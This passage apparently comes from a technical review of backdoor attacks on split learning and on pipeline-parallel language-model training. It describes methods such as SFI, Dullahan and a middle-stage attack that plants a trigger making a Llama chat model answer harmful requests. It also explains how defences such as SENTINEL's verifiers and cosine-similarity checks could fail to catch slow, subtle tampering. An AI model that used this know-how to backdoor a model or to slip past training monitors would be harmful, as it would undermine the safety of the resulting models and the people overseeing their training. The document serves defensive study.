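Shui and colleagues tested ProtoGuard-SL on CIFAR-10, on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and on records from a bank's marketing campaign. As before, one of four clients was malicious, but this time it poisoned 5% of the examples. The attacks were VILLAIN, BadVFL and the He attack, which Shui and colleagues call the SplitNN attack. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 89–95% of the time. VFLIP reduced the success rate to 27–39% and ProtoGuard-SL reduced it to 3–8%. Pruning and added noise did much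 worse. Clean accuracy with ProtoGuard-SL was never lower than without a defence.

The paper by Shui and colleagues cites SecureSplit and shares an author with it, but omits it from the comparison. The two papers' results aren't directly comparable because their experiments differ in the share of poisoned examples and the strength of the trigger. None of the three attackers adapted to ProtoGuard-SL either.

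With the default threshold setting of $\alpha=0.5$, the server discards about half of every class in every round, even if nobody attacks. The table gives the ranges for the three attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Threshold $\alpha$ | Share of each class kept | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 46–69% | 74–82% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 3–6% | 83–85% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 4–7% | 82–83% |
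| 0.9 | 10% | 3–9% | 52–57% |

The attack success rate falls sharply between 0.3 and 0.5 because of how much of the target class is poisoned. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, and a clean-label attack poisons only examples from the target class, so poisoning 5% of all examples poisons half of that class. A filter that removes 30% of the class must leave some poisoned examples, while one that removes 50% can in theory remove them all.

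If this explanation is right, the defence was working at its limit. An attacker who poisoned 6% of the examples would control a majority of the target class, and the medians would reflect the poisoned examples instead of the honest ones. SecureSplit needs an honest majority only over the whole batch. In its main tests, the attacker poisoned at most about a tenth of the target class.

Discarding the less typical half of each class could also harm honest clients with unusual data, as robust aggregation does. This harm would hardly show in the average accuracies in both papers. Those accuracies are also surprisingly high for CIFAR-10 networks with only fully connected layers, at 80% or more in most tests, so it would be useful for another team to repeat the experiments.

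### When clients take turns

ProtoGuard-SL needs labels on the server, so it can't be used in U-shaped split learning without changes. SecureSplit doesn't use labels. Dou and colleagues adapted it to a U-shaped network with ten clients, two of them malicious, that took turns. The server filtered the activations it received from the head. The table shows attack success rates.

| Dataset | No defence | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum | SafeSplit | SecureSplit |
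|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94% | 66% | 58% | 32% | 4% |
| Handwritten digits | 92% | 55% | 37% | 23% | 5% |
| CINIC-10 | 87% | 37% | 29% | 27% | 8% |
| ImageNette | 72% | 49% | 39% | 15% | 6% |

Multi-Krum came close to SafeSplit on CINIC-10, but its clean accuracy was 54%, compared with 60% for SafeSplit and 67% for SecureSplit.

SecureSplit's results are good, but its filter needs most of the activations in a batch to be honest, which is less certain in U-shaped training. In vertical split learning, the attacker shares every example with honest clients and has to infer labels to poison any of them. In U-shaped training, one client supplies the whole batch and also has the labels. Some attackers in SafeSplit's tests poisoned all of their data. If 80% of a batch is poisoned, the median lies among the poisoned activations, and the filter may remove the honest ones.

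The server could compare the batch with activations from earlier turns, but the head has changed since then, so the activations would again come from different models. A dishonest client also computes the loss and sends the server a gradient at the second cut, which this filter doesn't examine.

### A dishonest server

A malicious server can't add a trigger to the clients' photographs or edit their layers. In *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning*, Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek tested whether it could still plant a backdoor when the clients were honest and sent it their labels.

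In one attack, the server secretly trained an extra client model on its own data, half of it with triggers. It combined this model's loss with an honest client's loss and sent back gradients of the combined loss. In the other attack, the server passed half of the incoming activations through a network it had trained to make clean activations look poisoned.

The second attack's success rate was almost always near zero. The first worked well on handwritten digits with two of the three networks, reaching 100% in the best case. It mostly failed on clothing images and CIFAR-10, although it reached about 79% on both against StripNet, a small image network, when the client held only the first layer. These results used a large trigger of 8 by 8 pixels, and with a 4-by-4 trigger the best result on digits was 30%. Tajalli and colleagues concluded that split learning was highly resistant to such attacks.

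They explain this with the chain rule. Take a client layer $i$ with one neuron, weight $w$ and input $a^{(i-1)}$. If $z^{(i)}$ is the weighted input and $\sigma$ the activation function, the gradient for the weight is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a^{(i)}}\;\sigma'(z^{(i)})\;a^{(i-1)}$$

The server controls only the first factor. The other two depend on the client's own photographs, which have no triggers. To change the client's layer exactly as a triggered photograph would, the server would have to correct for the difference between clean and triggered inputs at every layer, and it can't see those inputs.

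This argument shows only that the server can't reproduce one particular training run, so other gradients might still plant a backdoor. It also doesn't cover a backdoor that sits entirely in the server's layers, which is how Tajalli and colleagues explain the result on digits. They suggest that the client's few layers pass the shape of the trigger on to the server without having learned it. Handwritten letters gave almost the same results as digits, while reducing the clothing images from ten classes to five didn't help the attack, so the simplicity of the images seems to matter more than the number of classes.

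### Two attacks that succeeded

In 2024, Yu, Zeng and colleagues, in *Chronic Poisoning*, reported a server-side attack called SFI, for "steal, finetune and implant". The server first trains the main task normally and uses what its layers have learned to build a shadow model, which plays the role of the client's layers but responds to the trigger. It then tunes the shadow model and its own layers to work together. Finally, it sends gradients that push the honest clients' layers to produce activations like those of the shadow model. (Khan and Michalas list SFI among client-side attacks, but the attacker is the server.)

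*Dullahan* (Pu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) attacks U-shaped split learning, where the server has no labels. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes server-side attacks as much harder in this setting. The server trains honestly and keeps the activations it receives in the last epoch. After training, it builds a rough copy of the head and uses it to estimate how a trigger would change the activations. It also clusters the backbone's outputs and works out which cluster belongs to the target class. It then fine-tunes the backbone so that it maps triggered activations to that cluster and gives the same outputs as before for other activations.

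The table compares the assumptions and the results on CIFAR-10.

| | Tajalli and colleagues | SFI | Dullahan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server has the clients' labels | Yes | Yes | No |
| Server's own data | 6,250–25,000 images, as many as each client had | 500–2,500 images | 5,000–6,000 images |
| Server knows the structure of the client's layers | Yes | No | Tested both ways |
| Position of the cut | After one to three early parts of small networks | Before or after the first block of ResNet-18 | After 3 to 10 layers of larger networks |
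| Time of the attack | During training | During training | After training |
| Messages to clients | Altered gradients | Altered gradients | Unaltered |
| Attack success on CIFAR-10 | Mostly low | 87–92% | 75–81% |
| Loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Small in many runs | 4–6 points | About 1 point |

The difference probably comes from the attack method, because what the server knew doesn't explain it. Tajalli and colleagues' server had labels, knew the structure of the client's layers and had more data than the servers in the other two studies, yet its attacks were the least successful. Those attacks fed poisoned examples to the server's layers and relied on the gradients to carry the backdoor over to the client. SFI instead trains the client's layers to imitate a specific model, and Dullahan doesn't need to change the client's layers at all.

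The effect of moving the cut fits this explanation. Tajalli and colleagues' attack got weaker as the client held more layers, probably because less of the trigger reached the server in a recognisable form. SFI's success rate on CIFAR-10 instead rose from 86.8% with the cut before the first block to 91.8% with the cut after it, and it also rose on the other three datasets. Yu and colleagues suggest that the extra layers gave the client more capacity to learn the trigger. The position of the cut made little difference to Dullahan, in which the server can estimate the trigger's effect at a later layer of the backbone and change only the layers after that.

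Dullahan relies on the client's layers passing on some trace of the trigger, which is probably also why the earlier attack succeeded on digits. Pu and colleagues found that the attack doesn't need a good copy of the head. In one test, it worked with a copy that was only 55% accurate when combined with the real backbone and tail, compared with 81% for the real network. When the server didn't know the structure of the head, the attack still succeeded about 70 to 75% of the time with two of the three networks.

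Split learning therefore seems to have resisted two particular methods, not server-side backdoors in general. The comparison is rough because nobody has tested all three approaches with the same networks, cuts and triggers.

### What clients can check

Yu and colleagues describe two ways for clients to detect a dishonest server. Both target a server that manipulates gradients to reconstruct private data, but backdoor attacks during training also alter gradients.

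In SplitGuard, a client occasionally sends examples with deliberately wrong labels. If the server is training the classifier, these should produce noticeably different gradients from correctly labelled examples, for the same reason that the shop could tell from gradients who had repaid. If the server is steering the client's layers towards some other goal, the wrong labels may hardly change the gradients. In the other method, the client compares the gradients it receives with the pattern it would expect from honest training, in which labels influence the gradients, so it doesn't need to send wrong labels.

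Pu and colleagues write that earlier server-side attacks are easy to detect because they alter gradients, while Yu and colleagues say that clients would find SFI hard to notice. Neither team ran a detector against SFI, so their work doesn't show whether these methods would catch it. While SFI implants the backdoor, it also trains the client's layers on the main task with the real labels, so wrong labels would still change the gradients. This could make SFI harder to detect than a data-reconstruction attack.

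Clients could also monitor clean accuracy. On handwritten digits, SFI lowered it from 99.1% to 94.3%, or about six times as many errors. A client that tested the model regularly might notice the drop, though it would need to know what accuracy to expect.

None of this helps against Dullahan, because the server behaves honestly until training ends. Pu and colleagues tried adding noise to the clients' training data. The attack still succeeded 69 to 87% of the time on CIFAR-10, and the noise lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 81% to as low as 74%. They recommend that clients examine the server's part of the network after training.

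Detecting a backdoor is difficult while the server keeps the backbone to itself. A client could search for a trigger by sending test images through the network, but a dishonest server could use a clean copy of the backbone during the search and switch to the poisoned one afterwards. The server could publish a hash of the backbone at the end of training and later prove that it used the same parameters for each prediction. This would stop the server from switching backbones, but not from planting a backdoor before it publishes the hash.

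The safest option is to give the clients the complete network, so that they can search it for triggers, prune neurons or fine-tune it. Retraining only the last layer may not be enough. When Tajalli and colleagues retrained it on clean digit images, the success rate of their strongest backdoor fell from 100% to 57%.

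## A dishonest stage in pipeline-parallel training of language models

Large language models are often too big for one machine. In pipeline parallelism, several machines each hold a block of consecutive layers, called a stage. The first stage turns a piece of text into activations, which pass through the remaining stages in order. The last stage predicts the next word at each position and computes the loss. Gradients then travel back through the stages, and each machine uses them to adjust its own layers. Many small batches move through the pipeline at once to keep stages from sitting idle.

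Pipeline training uses messages like those in split learning, but the parties take part for different reasons. A client in split learning brings private data, whereas in pipeline training the organiser usually supplies the text, often from a public collection. The other parties lend only computing power, so they are workers rather than clients in the sense used so far.

Large runs combine pipeline parallelism with data parallelism. Several workers hold copies of the same stage, process different batches and periodically average their parameters, much as in federated averaging but only within that stage.

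### Who trains language models this way

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe an open run by the company Pluralis Research. Over 40 days, 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, helped to train a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The model had seven stages. Outsiders could hold only middle stages, while Pluralis ran the first and last ones itself. It also supplied most of the computing power, at least for part of the run: a snapshot of the dashboard by Pluralis shows 92% from the company and 8% from contributors. A run with 13 billion parameters followed in September 2026, according to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*

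Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, reports a two-day test by the company Macrocosmos of a larger model, with 100 billion parameters, 16 stages and three copies of each stage. The test used 48 rented graphics processors in five US data centres, and the company has yet to open training at this scale to untrusted participants. Its earlier open run with a smaller model, in June 2025, collapsed almost immediately from both overload and attacks.

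Other projects that train over the internet, such as INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, use data parallelism alone. Every participant holds the whole model, so the defences for parallel federated learning apply more directly. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* reports that internet training still uses about a thousand times less compute than centralised training.

### A backdoor from one middle stage

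Early research on dishonest stages was about sabotage. *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) tested a stage that reversed the sign of its activations or sent random noise instead of gradients. Noise in 70% of training steps raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) at least sevenfold, which anyone watching the loss would notice.

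Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues published the first backdoor attack on pipeline parallelism in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026). They fine-tuned Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a small public chat model, on conversations about finance. They split its 16 layers into four stages, and the attacker controlled the second. The attacker wanted the model to answer harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger word.

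The attacker sees its own layers, the activations that reach it and the gradients that come back. It doesn't see the text or the model's answers, and it can't change the training data or anyone else's layers. It knows which public model the training started from and which layers it holds. An attacker unsure of its position could prepare for every possible stage, with extra work.

A stage that cannot see the training text can still reconstruct some of it, though the backdoor attack did not require this. In *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (Dai, Lu and Zhou, 2025), the third of six stages reconstructed training text from the activations it received, including 62% of private email addresses in one test. Fine-tuning changes a model's activations only slightly, so the attacker could practise the reconstruction on public text with the public model.

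Before joint training starts, the attacker prepares a backdoored version of its own layers while holding the rest of the public model fixed. During joint training, it gradually moves its layers towards that version. CollaPois, an attack on federated learning, similarly pulls the shared model towards a target trained in advance.

The trigger cut the alignment rate, the share of harmful prompts that got a safe response, from 80% to 6%. A separate model, Llama Guard 3, classified the responses as safe or unsafe. The attack success rate was therefore 94%. An honestly fine-tuned model also gave unsafe responses about 20% of the time, so the backdoor accounts for roughly 74 of those 94 percentage points. The loss on finance conversations hardly changed.

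Ersoy and colleagues then trained the finished model to refuse harmful requests, and the attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time. As in other cases, fine-tuning failed to remove the backdoor, probably because the safety examples did not contain the trigger.

When the attacker instead made its whole change at the start, the safety training erased the backdoor. Ersoy and colleagues conclude that the gradual method is more robust. But the gradual method also finished later, so the finance training had less time to wear the backdoor away. Testing a one-off change late in training would help separate the two explanations.

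Another weakness of a pipeline with one worker per stage is that, unlike in a ring, nobody else trains the attacker's layers. Honest workers can only adjust their own layers to compensate.

The evidence comes from one small model, one dataset and one position in the pipeline. The attacker also needs a public model to prepare the attack. In a run that starts from random parameters, such as Agora's, the other stages change greatly during training, so a version of one stage prepared early on would probably stop working with them. Ersoy and colleagues left defences to future work.

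### SENTINEL: checking what passes between stages

A month earlier, *Sentinel* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) had proposed a defence that places trusted machines called verifiers between the stages. All activations and gradients pass through the verifiers, which inspect them. A verifier does no training and needs no graphics processor.

Training begins with about 1,000 steps in which every worker is honest. During this time each verifier builds up a running average of the activations at its point in the pipeline:

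$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\bar h_t$$

Here $\bar h_t$ is the average activation over the stage's workers at step $t$. With $\beta=0.9$, the newest activations have a weight of 0.1 in the running average. The verifier keeps a similar running average for gradients, with $\beta=0.8$.

After that, it compares every message with the running average from the step before, using four measures. They are the average absolute difference, the distance after rescaling both to the same mean and spread, the share of values whose sign differs, and a measure of how differently the values are distributed. For each measure, it knows the quartiles $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ of recent honest deviations, and it flags a worker whose deviation $\Gamma$ satisfies

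$$|\Gamma - q_2| \ge k\,(q_3-q_1)$$

Suppose the quartiles are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. With $k=1.5$, a usual starting value, the verifier flags any value that is 0.7 or lower, or 1.3 or higher. It then adjusts $k$ to keep the false-alarm rate low, for example below 1%.

A worker is banned after five violations, or immediately if a deviation is a hundred times over the limit. After 100 clean steps, a worker's violation count goes down by one. Corrupted activations also make every later stage's output look wrong, so the verifier that detects them signals later verifiers to ignore the affected batch. During the backward pass, workers receive the running average of the gradients instead of the real ones.

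SENTINEL assumes that the verifiers and the first and last stages are honest, and that fewer than half the workers in every stage are dishonest. The last condition is stricter than it looks because it must hold in every stage at once. In their main experiments, Dolatabadi and colleagues used 16 stages of eight workers each and placed exactly two or three attackers in each attacked stage. If each worker in the 14 middle stages instead had a one-in-four chance of being dishonest, independently of the others, the chance that attackers would make up at least half of some stage would be about 80%.

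They do prove a guarantee for random assignment. With $p$ stages of $d$ workers, every stage has an honest majority with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ if the number of attackers is at most

$$b \le \frac{dp}{2} - p\sqrt{\frac d2 \ln\frac p\epsilon}$$

For 16 stages, eight workers per stage and $\epsilon=0.05$, the right-hand side is negative, so the guarantee does not apply. With 100 workers per stage, it holds even if about a third of them are dishonest.

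### More than 75 attacks, all meant to disrupt

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested more than 75 attack set-ups, mostly on a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of banned workers that were dishonest) with recall (the share of dishonest workers that the verifiers caught):

$$F_1 = \frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

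The table gives some of the results when a quarter of the workers were dishonest. Honest training ended with a validation loss (the loss on text held back from training) of 3.82.

| Attack | F1 score | Loss without SENTINEL | Loss with SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations replaced by zeros | 100% | 11.76 | 3.81 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 94.1% | 7.68 | 3.84 |
| Noise added to activations | 88.0% | 3.89 | 3.83 |
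| Gradients replaced by random values | 100% | 9.60 | 3.82 |
| Gradients reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| 1% of gradient signs flipped | 0% | 3.98 | 3.99 |

Most of SENTINEL's F1 scores were above 90%, but Dolatabadi and colleagues overstate the result when they say the scores were "consistently" above 90%. SENTINEL missed four of the gradient attacks entirely. It scored 87 to 90% when 37.5% of workers were dishonest and used a mixture of attacks, and 80% on a model with 4 billion parameters.

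They answer that missed attacks do little harm, and the losses in the table support this. They also prove that if attackers stay below the threshold, the final model still ends up near a good solution, though how far away it can be grows with the threshold. For sabotage, this is a reasonable defence of a detector that misses some attacks, because those too weak to detect are also too weak to ruin the model.

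### Would a backdoor register?

That argument fails for backdoors because the loss on ordinary text doesn't measure their harm. The attack by Ersoy and colleagues left this loss almost unchanged. As with the guarantees for robust aggregation, a backdoored model may well lie inside the neighbourhood that the theorem allows.

SENTINEL is also likely to miss the attack for practical reasons. The attacker runs its layers correctly on every batch, but with altered parameters, so its messages are real activations and not noise or old values. The trigger never has to appear during training, so the verifiers never see how the altered layers respond to it. As in split learning, honest activations vary a good deal, so the limits can't be tight. And because the attacker changes its layers slowly, the running average can follow the changes.

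SENTINEL might still detect a backdoor if it consistently shifts activations on ordinary text in a way the loss doesn't reveal, since a verifier could compare the stage with seven honest copies. Neither team tested SENTINEL against the backdoor attack. SENTINEL's assumptions fail anyway in the set-up of Ersoy and colleagues, because the attacker was the only worker in its stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors among the threats that remain.

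They suggest running the checks on the organiser-controlled machines that already relay messages between stages. Such machines handled all the traffic in the 8.6-billion-parameter Agora run. Pluralis notes that the September run let workers send activations directly to each other. This removes a convenient place for a verifier.

### Averaging the copies of a stage

Averaging the copies also dilutes one attacker's change, but a patient attacker can keep adding to the change, as in federated learning.

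Robust aggregation should suit this setting better than it suits hospitals. The organiser gives all the workers text from the same collection, so honest copies ought to differ less than the updates of clients with private data, which would make an attacker's changes harder to disguise.

Agora doesn't use a robust rule. Every 20 steps, the workers in a stage average a different 5% of its parameters, and each worker's weight in the average depends on how many examples it has processed. Each worker keeps its own count, so one running altered software could overstate it unless the organiser checked. Only Pluralis's machines compute the averages, so changing the rule would be fairly easy. Each machine receives one slice of the parameters from every worker, which is enough to compute a median, but Krum would need the distances added up across slices.

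For now, the run relies on admission checks. Pluralis verifies that a new worker is running the unmodified program, identifies the worker, and can refuse to renew its access. But Avraham and colleagues write that once a worker is admitted, the operator has no direct way to confirm that it is doing its work.

Dolatabadi and colleagues combined SENTINEL with Krum and with Bulyan, and training went nearly as well as before. This shows only that the methods are compatible, because the attackers tampered with messages between stages, not with the averaging. Three of the eight workers in a stage were also dishonest, while Krum's guarantee allows at most two and Bulyan's allows one. With three copies per stage, as in Orion-100B, Krum guarantees nothing against even one attacker, although a median still works in principle.

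### Recomputing the work

In pipeline training, the organiser already has the text, so someone else can redo a worker's calculation and compare the results. This is perhaps the defenders' biggest advantage. A hospital can't let others repeat its training in this way, because it would have to hand over its patients' records.

Lu and colleagues proposed that each stage also hold a copy of the previous stage's layers and repeat its work before continuing. Dolatabadi and colleagues say that duplicating work gives perfect detection, but estimate that it halves training speed, from about 13,000 to 6,500 tokens per second in their example. Two dishonest neighbouring stages could probably evade detection by working together.

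Checking a sample of the work takes less computation than checking all of it. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes the system behind Orion-100B, in which a validator picks a worker at random, copies its parameters and reruns part of its training. Workers don't know when they are being checked. The validator compares its activations with the worker's by cosine similarity instead of requiring an exact match, because different graphics processors give slightly different results even for honest work.

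That tolerance makes backdoors harder to catch. If an attacker's change moves an activation vector sideways by 5% of its length, the cosine similarity is still 0.999. Copying the worker's parameters at the start also makes any earlier tampering part of the baseline, so the check can detect only tampering that occurs while the worker is being observed.

Dolatabadi and colleagues object that random checks are too slow, since some attacks ruin a model within a few steps. The objection is weaker for backdoors. Suppose a validator makes exact comparisons on a random 5% of steps. It would have a 5% chance of catching a worker that tampers in one step, a 40% chance if the worker tampers in ten steps, and a 92% chance if it tampers in fifty. The gradual attack survived safety training, unlike the one-off attack, but it also gives the validator more chances to catch it.

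Exact comparison requires identical arithmetic. Computers round after each addition, so $(a+b)+c$ and $a+(b+c)$ can differ in the last digits, and different processors add in different orders. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, fix the order and build a checking protocol on top:

1. At least two providers carry out the same training job and publish hashes of their results.
2. If the hashes differ, a referee compares hashes from earlier checkpoints to find the first training step where the providers disagree.
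3. Within that step, the referee finds the first operation on which they disagree, such as one matrix multiplication.
4. The referee repeats that single operation and rejects the provider that got it wrong.

The result is correct if at least one provider is honest, and the referee needs only a small fraction of the computing power. Hashes reveal even the smallest difference, so making a backdoor subtle doesn't prevent its detection. The protocol would detect the attack by Ersoy and colleagues, which depends on adding something to the parameters that the agreed program doesn't include.

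Using two providers doubles the work, and the fixed order adds around 60% for a model with a billion parameters, so the total is about 3.2 times the work of ordinary training. A cryptographic proof would take at least 10,000 times as much work as the training itself. Agora would also be awkward to replay, because batches take random routes and averaging runs in the background. A checker would need a record of every message that a worker received, and in what order.

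Recomputation also does not detect poisoned training data. If someone has planted poisoned text in a public collection, every honest provider that trains on it will reproduce the same backdoor.

### Testing the finished model

An organiser who ends up with the whole model can test it before release, but has to find an unknown trigger. It might be feasible to add each token in a 100,000-token vocabulary to a few harmful requests and look for a sudden change in the model's responses, but there are ten billion possible two-token triggers.

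After fine-tuning, the organiser could also try a defence that Ersoy and colleagues didn't test. It still has the public model, so it can restore the original version of one stage at a time and measure how the model's behaviour changes. In their attack, the backdoor starts out in a single stage, so restoring that stage should remove most of it. The model would lose what those layers had learned about finance and might need further training. It would be practical for the organiser to do this for every stage an outsider controls, without knowing which one was dishonest.

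Testing during training is harder because a single stage can't answer a prompt. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) presents CHORUS, a defence for networks in which each participant has a complete model and exchanges adapters (small sets of extra parameters) with others. Each participant probes the adapters it receives, and neighbours pool their findings and vote. This cut the average attack success rate among the attacker's neighbours from 48–63% to at most 2.2%. In a pipeline, the organiser could similarly combine a worker's copy of a stage with trusted copies of the other stages and probe the resulting model. The testers would still have to detect the backdoor without knowing its trigger, which may be easier when the backdoor makes the model refuse requests, as in CHORUS's tests, than in other cases.

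Some organisers don't want anyone to hold the finished model, because participants could then use it without paying. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by regularly scrambling the parameters where two stages meet. If $V$ is the last matrix of one stage and $U$ the first of the next, the workers replace them with $VT$ and $T^{-1}U$ for a random invertible matrix $T$. The product stays the same, but stages copied at different times don't work together. With single numbers, 3 and 4 might become 6 and 2. Both pairs multiply to 12, but the new 6 times the old 4 is 24.

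Scrambling would spoil a backdoored stage prepared in advance, unless the attacker converted it to match. A worker that stays in its stage could do this, since it takes part in every scrambling at its own boundaries. Scrambling hinders defenders more, because nobody can restore an earlier version of a stage or prune the whole network, and searching for triggers by backpropagation would require every stage to cooperate, including a dishonest one.
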